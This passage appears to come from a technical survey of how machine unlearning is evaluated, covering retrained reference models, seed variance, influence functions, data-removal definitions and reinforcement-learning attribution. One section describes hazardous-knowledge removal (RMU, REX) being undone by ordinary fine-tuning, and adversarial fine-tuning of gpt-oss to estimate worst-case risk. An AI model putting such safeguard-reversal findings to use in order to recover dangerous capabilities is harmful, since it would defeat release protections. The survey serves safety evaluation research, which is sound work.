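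A hypothetical case shows how the targets differ. A language model scores 80% on four-choice questions about a dangerous pathogen, where guessing would give 25%. A reference model trained without any text on the pathogen scores 45%, because general biology is enough to answer some of the questions. After training on 1,000 documents about the pathogen, the reference model reaches 70%. Experts decide that no model scoring above 40% should be released.

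- Matching the model trained without the topic requires a score of about 45%, with much the same pattern of right and wrong answers. A score of 25% would be a failure.
- Matching its relearning cost requires that the model need about 1,000 documents to reach 70%. The score before relearning can be anything below that.
- Meeting the risk threshold requires a score of 40% or less, by any means.

| Model | Score | Documents needed to reach 70% | Matches the reference's score | Matches its relearning cost | Meets the threshold |
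|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0 | No | No | No |
| Original, heavily suppressed | 30% | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Original, suppressed to the reference's level | 45% | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Retrained without the topic | 45% | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrained without the topic, then suppressed | 30% | 1,000 | No | Yes | Yes |

The retrained model meets both targets defined in terms of it but is still too dangerous to release. That possibility is the main argument for a threshold. Experiments are needed to determine whether models trained on filtered data are safe. The verdict also depends on where the threshold is set. If the experts had set it at 85%, the original model would pass and the developer would have nothing to remove.

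The targets also need different information. To build the reference, someone has to decide which texts are about the pathogen and find them all. If the model is trained in several stages, they also have to fix the order of the stages, which Yu and colleagues found to affect the outcome of unlearning. A threshold needs none of this, but someone has to decide how much help is too much, which the DeepMind paper acknowledges is difficult. Evaluators have to turn a phrase such as "meaningfully increases" an amateur's ability to cause harm into a number, and they have to rely on substitutes such as multiple-choice questions because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur succeeds in building a weapon.

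### Can a threshold do without a reference?

The obvious objection is in the second row of the table, where the heavily suppressed model passes the threshold even though twenty documents would undo the suppression. If only passing counts, developers have every reason to choose the easiest way to lower the score, which will usually be suppression.

The objection is realistic. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representation of hazardous text, lowered Intern-S2's score on hazardous biology questions to 37.4%. Standard fine-tuning, meant to improve the model rather than attack it, then raised the score to 82.0%, close to the 84.5% that the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. The paper's own method, REX, directs hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the network that the developer can remove before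 release. Its model scored 55.0% after fine-tuning, which is much better, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from knowledge that was never removed and how much any model would have after the same fine-tuning. Separating the two would require fine-tuning a model that never had the knowledge.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that developers should test a model against the threshold after an attack, as OpenAI did before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and hacking challenges for cybersecurity. The resulting model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level.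 This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The evaluation compared the fine-tuned model with other existing models, so it did not require a version of gpt-oss retrained without the dangerous topics.

In the made-up case, the same procedure would catch the heavily suppressed model at once. The objection therefore works against a threshold applied to the model as it stands, but not against one applied after serious fine-tuning. Asking for more would be hard to justify for a release decision, because an attacker doesn't care whether a capability was recovered or newly taught.

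How much fine-tuning is enough remains unsettled. With enough data and compute, an attacker could teach the topic even to the retrained reference, so every model fails eventually. The DeepMind paper suggests effort comparable to a motivated attacker's, but calls the right amount an open question. It also cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other techniques, improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. A developer that keeps its weights private can respond to such a discovery by adding a filter or restricting access. Once the weights are public, it can't do either for the copies people already have, so its estimate of the attacker's effort has to allow for techniques not yet invented.

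## Does training randomness leave a definite reference?

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, so it isn't obvious which of the possible retrained models should be the reference. Yet comparing a model with a retrained reference, whether by its answers or by how much training it needs to relearn something, assumes that retraining has a definite result.

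Training involves random choices beyond the initial weights and the order of the data. Developers of image classifiers usually augment the pictures with small random changes, such as flips and shifts. In a language model, the seed can also change the text sequences. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) shuffled whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produced different sequences. Hardware adds a little more variation through rounding.

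### Four possible references

Let $s$ stand for all of these random choices, and $s_0$ for the ones that produced the original model. At least four things could serve as the reference for a measured behaviour $m$:

- one retrained model, $m(A(D \setminus S, s))$, for whatever $s$ the developer happens to draw
- the average over seeds, $\mathbb{E}_s[m(A(D \setminus S, s))]$
- the whole distribution of $m(A(D \setminus S, s))$ as $s$ varies
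- the fixed-seed counterfactual, $m(A(D \setminus S, s_0))$, which is how this particular model would have turned out

Retrained models can give the same answer very different probabilities. In Cho and colleagues' example of the dermatologist in Taipei, the three retrained models gave one answer probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The average, about 25%, isn't close to any of the three.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two kinds of error in a prediction $\hat f$ of a retrained model's output $f$:

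$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but no method can reduce the second, which comes from the seed, unless the seed is known. For the dermatologist, a perfect prediction of the average would still typically miss a single retrained model by about 12 percentage points, though this is a rough estimate because it is based on only three models.

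### How much repeated runs differ

The most extensive measurements come from small image classifiers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Each run made 64 passes through the data. Average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

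Nearly all of this spread came from luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Whether a network got one image right was also almost independent of whether it got another right. For example, about 36% of the networks correctly classified one test image and 61% another. If the two results were independent, 22.0% would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%.

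Independent errors still produce some spread in test accuracy, just as a hundred coin tosses rarely give exactly fifty heads. Any spread beyond that is a sign that some networks are really better than others. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, Jordan's estimate of the real variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big),$$

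where $n$ is the number of test images. Independent errors alone predict a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. That leaves a real standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Repeated runs therefore agree closely on how accurate the network is, but not on which images it gets right.

The real differences between training runs are larger on images unlike the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. This probably matters for unlearning, because a topic removed from the training data is unlike what the retrained model was trained on.

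Jordan also tested how much each source of randomness contributes. After four passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when all the sources varied. After 64 passes the two figures were 0.158 and 0.160, so varying the initial weights alone produced nearly all of the spread.

Jordan tested an even smaller change by multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and keeping everything else the same. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as many as the 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. The experiment replicated a 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen.

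For language models, researchers have far fewer runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, with five runs in each of three settings. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs are too few to rank these figures, but they fit Jordan's finding that varying a single source of randomness is enough to produce most of the spread.

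Van der Wal and colleagues compared models trained with ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers varied more. On two of the tests, Cohen's κ was about 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the models chose evenly among four options, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to about five questions in eight. Two of the ten largest models were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Someone who retrained only once at that size could easily have ended up with an unrepresentative reference.

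*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the seeds to measure how much the models' next-token probabilities differed. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike. The smallest ended about as far apart as they were before training, even though their predictions had improved throughout. Differences were greatest on nouns, verbs and other content words, and on rare tokens, where the trained models agreed less than the untrained ones. Forget sets are often about particular names and unusual facts, so the predictions that matter most in unlearning may be among the least reproducible. The trend with size is encouraging for larger models, but the largest studied had 410 million parameters, which is too small to settle how much the leading models would vary.

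### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose that removing some documents changes a language model's average loss by $\delta$, and that the loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds. A researcher trains $n$ models with the documents and $n$ without, then compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so for the effect to equal two standard errors,

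$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 0.008$, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the numbers are as follows.

| Hypothetical change in loss | Models needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 512 |
| 0.0001 | 51,200 |

Detecting an effect of 0.001 thus takes 1,024 training runs, and even that is optimistic, because if the true effect equals two standard errors, the measured effect will fall below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detection would take about 1,000 runs in each arm. The standard deviation is also uncertain because it comes from only five models. If losses follow a bell curve, its true value could plausibly be between 0.005 and 0.024, so reaching two standard errors could take from about 200 to 4,500 runs.

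A model's answer to a single question can be harder to estimate precisely than an average loss. For the test image that 36% of Jordan's networks got right, detecting a five-point change in that share would take about 740 runs in each arm. Researchers can reduce the total number of runs by using the same models to study many examples at once, as Feldman and Zhang did with their 2,000 models.

### Why sharing seeds may not help

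Giving the two arms the same seeds and comparing the models in pairs can reduce the noise. It removes all the noise when training estimates the mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. Suppose training begins at a random number and stops after covering 90% of the distance to the mean. From a start of 0, the estimate is 4.5 with all the data and 3.15 without the 11. From a start of 10, it is 5.5 and 4.15. The difference is 1.35 whenever the two runs share a starting point, but if one starts at 0 and the other at 10, it is either 0.35 or 2.35.

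If paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of pairs needed falls to $8(1-\rho)(\sigma/\delta)^2$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 512 pairs to 52.

In a neural network, the correlation may be close to zero. Removing a document changes every batch that contained it, which probably disturbs training at least as much as multiplying one weight by 1.001. If training amplifies that disturbance as it did in Jordan's networks, two models that start from the same seed end up about as different as two that start from different seeds.

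Sharing a seed can also fail because a shorter dataset is shuffled differently, so the two runs may have different batches from the first step. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping each removed example in its batch and giving it a weight of zero.

Shared seeds should be more useful when the forget set appears late in training. Jordan found that the later he altered the weight, the less the two networks disagreed. If a company used the contested data only in a short final round of fine-tuning, both arms can start from the same checkpoint, and small differences have less time to grow.

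### Removing an example can change the spread

Averaging over seeds discards information about how the outcomes vary. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes. Let $X$ be the measured behaviour of a model trained on all the data, and $Y$ that of a model trained without a certain example. They consider three measures of the example's influence:

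$$\text{mean: } \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y], \qquad \text{variance: } \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X), \qquad \text{Wasserstein: } W_2(X, Y).$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least that outcomes would have to move, in root-mean-square terms, to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally long lists of numbers, it is the root-mean-square difference between the lists after both are sorted and paired in order. Say three models trained with the example score 4, 5 and 6, and three trained without it score 1, 5 and 9. Both means are 5, so the mean influence is zero. But two of the three pairs differ by 3, so the Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt{(9+0+9)/3}$, or about 2.4.

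In a synthetic curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for the training example with the most influence on one prediction. Removing the point $x_{30}$ shifted the average prediction the most. Removing $x_{31}$ shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so it had the larger effect by the Wasserstein measure. An attribution score based on the average would have ranked $x_{31}$ too low.

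They found the same separation in a network that reads handwritten digits. They used influence functions to pick out training examples whose removal should change the variance of a measurement but barely change its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could use this method to find data that make training less repeatable.

### How influence functions emerge

To predict the distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models with different seeds and shift each one by an estimate of what removing the example would do. The most direct estimate, unrolled differentiation, follows the effect through every step of training. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount of weight taken away from the example $z_k$, and $r_t$ the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with $\epsilon$. Leaving out random batches, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

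$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta \nabla L(z_k, \theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of this one.

Once training settles down, $r_t$ stops changing. Setting $r_{t+1} = r_t$ then gives $H r = \nabla L(z_k, \hat\theta)$, or

$$r = H^{-1} \nabla L(z_k, \hat\theta).$$

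This is the influence function, with the opposite sign because $\epsilon$ now removes weight. For the 11 in the toy example it is −6, and multiplying that by 1/5 gives the familiar estimate of −1.2.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for random batches. The proof requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, training that settles in a local minimum, and some technical conditions. The loss can have more than one minimum, and each run can settle in its own and have its own influence function there. The formula leaves out any movement in directions where the loss is flat. When they trained a network to predict the strength of concrete, this movement hardly affected the outputs, and the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training. They also derive the influence function a second way, by treating the trained weights as a draw from a distribution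 concentrated where the loss is lowest.

These proofs give influence functions a firmer basis than the original derivation did, but they concern small changes to models that have already converged. Slightly shifting a finished model can't represent what would have happened if removing the example had led the run to a different minimum. If training is as sensitive as Jordan found, this might happen in many runs, and the estimated distribution could be wrong even if every derivative is right.

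Influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. Bae and colleagues attribute this to influence functions estimating a different quantity, and propose the proximal Bregman response function as a better target. The distributional view suggests another reason. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a comparison with a few retrained models mostly measures the effect of the seed. They show that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. This is modest evidence for the methods, since a prediction of no change would also be close.

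### Predicting one particular model

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the training noise by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Because training is deterministic, the question has one answer and $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is zero.

Their method, MAGIC, gives each training example a weight $w_i$, with 1 for included and 0 for removed, and treats the model's final output $f$ as a function of all the weights. It then predicts

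$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every example is included. The derivatives are exact. MAGIC computes them by working backwards through every step of the training run. This requires the model's state at each step, and storing them all would take too much memory, so the computer saves a few and recreates the rest by repeating short stretches of training.

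To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same random choices. For a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute size. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the derivatives give a linear approximation and the true response is curved.

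The comparison puts methods such as TRAK at a disadvantage, because they are designed to predict the average over seeds and the test measures predictions for one seed. This doesn't detract from MAGIC's accuracy. Averaging MAGIC's results over many seeds would also predict the average model, though it would take much more computation. A method that predicts only the average can't recover the result for any particular model.

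### Reconciling MAGIC with Jordan's result

Jordan's network became practically a different model after a tiny change to one weight, while MAGIC accurately predicts how removing 500 training images changes a similar network trained on the same dataset. Both results can be right because the training procedures differ.

A derivative is useful for prediction only if the output changes smoothly as the data weights change. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by making a small random change to the pixels of 1,000 training images, then making the same change again. In a smooth procedure, the second change should move most of the model's trained weights in the same direction as the first. Standard procedures did badly on this test, and their derivatives were often infinite.

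Some modifications made training much smoother. The most important were scaling down the network's final output and moving batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals, ahead of the activation functions. Wider networks also helped. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This fits Jordan's finding that disturbances matter less when they come later, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of anything the model learned in those first steps.

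Sensitivity to tiny changes therefore depends on the training procedure, and developers can reduce it. Repeating Jordan's one-weight test on a smoothed procedure would be informative. If smoothed procedures are as predictable as MAGIC's results suggest, two runs that differ in one weight should stay close together.

The fixed-seed counterfactual still exists for a model already trained in the standard way, but it may not mean much. Suppose a model answers a question correctly, but the same run without a certain document produces a model that answers it wrongly. If multiplying one weight by 1.001 would have changed the answer just as easily, the change shows little about what the document taught the model. Replacing the document with an irrelevant one might have had the same effect. To find out whether the document's content mattered, we would have to look at runs with many different seeds.

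The fixed-seed counterfactual also depends on the hardware and software, since a difference in numerical precision at the first step was enough to change Jordan's networks. Suliman and colleagues point out, in discussing training logs, that a verifier often can't obtain the original setup.

### Comparing two groups of models

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution, so a test needs many of each. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, designed such a test for image classifiers and named it KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. The test uses 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones. For an image $x$, let $P_x$ be the distribution of the margin across the retrained models and $Q_x$ the distribution across the unlearned ones. Then

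$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x \,\|\, Q_x),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A score of 0 is a perfect match. As a simplified example, consider only whether the margin is positive, which means that the classifier is right. If half of the retrained models get an image right but 90% of the unlearned ones do, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51.

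Georgiev and colleagues calculate the score for images in the forget set, the retain set and a set no model has seen, and report the average and the 95th percentile. Unlike membership inference, the score detects a classifier that has become completely random, because that classifier's margins are nothing like those of a retrained model.

KLoM compares outputs one image at a time, so two groups of models could match on every image but differ in which images they get right *together*. By the formula for run counts, with 100 models on each side, a shift in the average margin must be about 0.28 of the standard deviation across seeds to reach two standard errors. KLoM can therefore detect a clear failure on an image, but a low score doesn't rule out a small remaining influence.

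Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference distribution is "somewhat arbitrary". Any distribution of useful models that doesn't depend on the forget set would work, including models trained by a different algorithm. Like most other researchers, they normally use models trained by the original procedure without the forget set. That choice suits someone who wants to know how the deleted data affected the model. A company that only has to stop using someone's records could reasonably choose another reference.

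The same paper uses attribution to reach the reference. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the example to be forgotten, but it has no built-in stopping point, and the right one differs between examples. Georgiev and colleagues' method, Datamodel Matching, predicts a retrained model's outputs, then fine-tunes the original model to match them. On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, it came closer to the retrained models than existing methods, with far less compute than retraining.

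### What one retrained model can show

All four references have a clear meaning once the training procedure is specified in enough detail, but they differ in how much detail and how many runs they need.

| Reference | What has to be specified | What a single retraining shows |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained model | The procedure and the new seed | The reference itself, though another seed would give a different one |
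| Average over seeds | The procedure, including how it draws random choices | An estimate with a typical error of one standard deviation |
| Whole distribution | The same | One draw, with no information about the spread |
| Fixed-seed counterfactual | The original seed, the treatment of removed examples, and the hardware and software | The exact answer, if the run reproduces everything else |

The average and the distribution are the best references for most purposes, because they don't depend on accidents such as the precision of the first training step. One retrained model estimates the average well enough when the effect is much larger than the spread between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.008 between seeds, one model in each arm is enough to detect a change in loss above about 0.02. The gap of about 31 points between MUSE's original and retrained models on the news questions is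 very unlikely to come from the seed.

The choice of training seed is more likely to change the result when the tolerance is narrower. MUSE's privacy score, the relative difference between two AUCs, has to be within 5 points of zero. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.50, an unlearned model with 0.52 scores 4 and passes. If another seed had given the retrained model 0.49, the same unlearned model would score about 6 and fail. To set a tolerance that narrow, researchers need to know how much retrained models differ from one another. Yong and colleagues, for example, compared each unlearned classifier with ten retrained ones.

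## Which data must be missing, and from which stage of training?

A study can report its seeds, code and hardware and still leave "never trained on the data" undefined. Suppose a developer has to build a model that never trained on a certain news article. Other sites have copied the article, and later writers have paraphrased it. Removing it leaves less text to train on. The original model may have trained on it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. If that model then trained on its own answers, some of them may have depended on the article too. The retrained reference depends on how the developer handles each of these problems.

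### What counts as the data

Deleting every exact copy of a passage from the training data may not stop a retrained model from reproducing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages this way. They then deleted every exact copy of the completed 50-token passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch, which still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

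A stricter filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. About 1% of the passages survived, but the filter also removed 31% of the corpus.

Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text resembling a few of the surviving passages and found near-copies of each. Many came from templates, such as a website that uses the same paragraph for thousands of surnames and changes only the name. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

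The 40% figure may be too high for distinctive text. A distinctive news article probably has fewer near-copies than a template, so exact deletion may work better on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, also found that much of the memorised text was software licences and other boilerplate. On the other hand, exact deletion may not have caused all of the 60% to disappear. The researchers had picked passages that the first model completed, and a second model trained on the whole corpus with a new seed would probably have failed to complete some of them too.

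These results are a problem for definitions based on exact text. Developers commonly count a text as part of the training data if it shares a long enough run of tokens with that data. If the required run is long, the rule misses near-copies, but if it is short, the rule matches a third of the corpus. The rule is also easy to cheat. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for certain models to have seen, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original. The usual rule would count that text as absent from the training data, although anyone could have reconstructed it by comparing the versions.

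Removing all near-copies of the article would still leave other sources for what it reported. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact that no training document states. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function. The researchers designed these documents to contain the hints, so the experiments show that such inference is possible but not how often it happens with ordinary web text.

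Studies of grammar provide evidence from more ordinary text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. The retrained models still learned the construction from related phrases. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore check each removal by training two models, one with the relevant sentences and one without. Only the first should assign a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". If both do, the removed sentences weren't the only source from which the model could learn the rule.

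The retrained model can still be a good reference despite that outcome, because it correctly shows that the behaviour didn't depend on those sentences alone. Whether the other sources should also have been removed depends on the purpose. Removing the text and its near-copies may be enough for a copyright claim, but hiding a private fact means removing every document that states or implies it. For a dangerous capability, there may be no complete list of what to remove, which is why Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish the listed examples from all the examples of a behaviour.

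### What takes its place

The five-token filter removed about 10.4 billion of the 33.6 billion tokens. Someone retraining on the remaining 23.2 billion could stop early, repeat some of the text, or add new text. The comparison below assumes the original run went through the corpus once.

| Design | Training steps | Average passes over the retained text | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 31% fewer | 1 | None |
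| Repeated retained data | Same number | 1.45 | None |
| Fresh replacement data | Same number | 1 | 10.4 billion tokens |

A reference model trained for fewer steps differs from the original in how much it was trained, as well as in lacking the data. The learning rate usually decreases on a schedule during a run, so the researcher has to either cut the schedule off while the rate is still high or compress it to fit the shorter run.

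Repeating the retained data keeps the number of steps the same, but the model sees that text more often and may memorise more of it.

Fresh data avoid both problems, but the comparison is then between the removed data and their replacements. In the toy example of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, replacing the 11 with a 6 lowers the mean by 1, while removing it lowers the mean by 1.5. New text can also contain the material that the researcher removed, so it has to go through the same filter.

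Researchers can separate the effect of losing particular data from the effect of losing data in general by also removing a random set of the same size and comparing the results. Feldman and Zhang made this comparison on ImageNet and found that most of the fall in accuracy would have happened whichever images they removed.

Researchers can also edit the data instead of deleting it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced the names of people, places and events with placeholder tokens and trained a model from scratch. The model still trains on the sentences, but can't connect the facts in them to a name. Used as a reference, this model would show the effect of the names, but not of the documents.

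When a single article is removed, it hardly matters whether retraining uses fewer steps or fills the gap with fresh data, because the gap is tiny. When the gap is large, fewer steps suit a deletion request, where the natural comparison is the same recipe on a smaller dataset. Fresh data come closer to what would have happened if the developer had a fixed token budget, since the developer would have filled the gap with something else. Retraining with several different replacements would show how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

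### Which stages to run again

If the article appeared in both pretraining and fine-tuning, repeating the fine-tuning without it produces a model that was still trained on it during pretraining. Skipping the fine-tuning altogether leaves the same problem and also removes everything else the model learned at that stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model would have behaved if one stage of its training had never happened.

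They define this counterfactual in terms of the training state, which includes more than the weights. Many training procedures use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Leaving out weight decay, the update at step $k$ is

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1},$$

where $G_k$ is the average gradient of the batch, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum factor, often 0.9. The velocity $v$ is a fading sum of past gradients. During a skipped stage, by this definition, both $\theta$ and $v$ stay as they were.

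To check their estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models in two ways:

- To skip single batches, they ran the original training loop and left out those updates. The learning-rate schedule advanced as usual, and the skipped batches did not change the velocity.
- To skip a whole stage, they started the next one from the checkpoint saved before the skipped stage. They also reset the velocity and the learning-rate schedule.

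In one experiment, a model was trained on upright digits, then on digits rotated 45 degrees, then on digits rotated 90 degrees. Skipping the second stage meant starting the third from the model trained only on upright digits.

Resetting the velocity discards the direction and speed that training had built up. If every gradient were $g$, a momentum factor of 0.9 would bring the velocity to $10g$. After a reset, the first step uses only $g$, a tenth of the usual size. The velocity recovers over the following steps, but the total shortfall equals nine full-sized steps. Real gradients vary, so this is only a rough guide. In optimizers such as Adam, a reset also discards the running averages of squared gradients used to scale each parameter's step.

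If the developer reset the optimizer between stages in the original run, the retraining run should do the same. If the original run carried the velocity over, a reset would introduce a second change besides the removal. The reset isn't needed to prevent contamination, because the velocity saved before the skipped stage contains nothing from that stage.

The learning-rate schedule raises a similar choice. Suppose the rate falls steadily from 1 to 0 over three equal stages, so the third stage originally began at a third of the starting rate. If the developer skips the second stage and restarts the schedule for the third, the third begins at the full rate and can change the model much more.

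These choices affected the study's results, because Zhang and colleagues used the retrained models as the ground truth for a method that estimates a stage's effect without retraining. For a model that judged hair colour in photographs of faces, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. The bound they proved on the method's error grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage, which fits the idea that early changes have longer to spread. The correlations didn't follow this pattern on chest X-rays, where the third stage had the lowest, at 0.74.

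### When the model produces its own later data

So far, removing data has left the rest of the dataset unchanged. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, where a model acts, receives rewards and learns from them. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, points out that removing one experience changes what the model does next, and therefore what it later trains on. The same happens when developers train a language model on its own answers.

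Rege distinguishes two counterfactuals. In a replay, the altered model trains on the same later data that the original run recorded, while in a recollection it collects new data through its own actions. The two are the same when the dataset is fixed.

A learner choosing between two slot machines, A and B, shows how they can differ. Let $p$ be its probability of choosing A. When a machine pays out, the learner shifts towards it by an amount that is larger if the choice was improbable:

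$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \begin{cases} \eta/p & \text{if A paid 1} \\ -\eta/(1-p) & \text{if B paid 1.} \end{cases}$$

In the example behind Rege's proof, the learner starts with a 1/4 chance of choosing A, chooses it and receives a reward of 1. With a step size $\eta$ of $(\ln 3)/4$, the resulting update raises the chance of choosing A to 1/2. Without the update, the chance stays at 1/4.

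For the second round, suppose both machines always pay 1 and the step size is 2. The table gives the learner's final chance of choosing A.

| Choice in round 2 | With the first update | Without the first update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| B | 1.8% | 2.3% |

In the original run, the learner chooses each machine half the time in round 2, so its final chance of choosing A averages 50.0%. A replay that omits the first update but keeps those even odds gives an average of 51.1%. By that measure, the first reward slightly *reduced* the learner's preference for A. Both figures in the last column are higher because a learner that rarely chooses A shifts more when A gives a reward, and less when B does.

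When the data are collected again, the learner without the first update chooses A only a quarter of the time. Its average final chance of choosing A is 0.25 × 99.9% + 0.75 × 2.3%, or about 26.7%. By this measure, the first reward raised the final chance of choosing A by 23 points, because it made the learner much more likely to pick A again and be rewarded for it.

Rege proves that the two measures can have opposite signs, and that they nearly agree when the steps are small and the learner never becomes too sure of either choice. The example is so stark because its second step is large. The proofs don't show how far apart the measures are in the training of real language models, which is an empirical question.

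Rege shows that two environments can give identical results in every possible replay but different results in a recollection, because replays don't show how the source of the data would respond to a changed model. The recorded data is enough when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known, because a researcher can then reweight the recorded outcomes. In the example, the A row would count half as much as before and the B row one and a half times as much, which gives the 26.7% without new data. Reweighting doesn't work if users ask different questions because the model has changed and nobody knows how those questions would differ.

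Replay matches an ordinary deletion request more closely, because such a request concerns recorded data. But it keeps later records that might never have existed without the deleted one. A researcher who wants to know how the model would have turned out if the event had taught it nothing needs to re-collect the later data.

### Is the retain-only model a gold standard?

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, compare unlearned models with models trained only on the retain set. But they say a retain-only model is "not a gold-standard oracle", because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set, the model comes from one training recipe, and other models trained on the same data could be equally valid.

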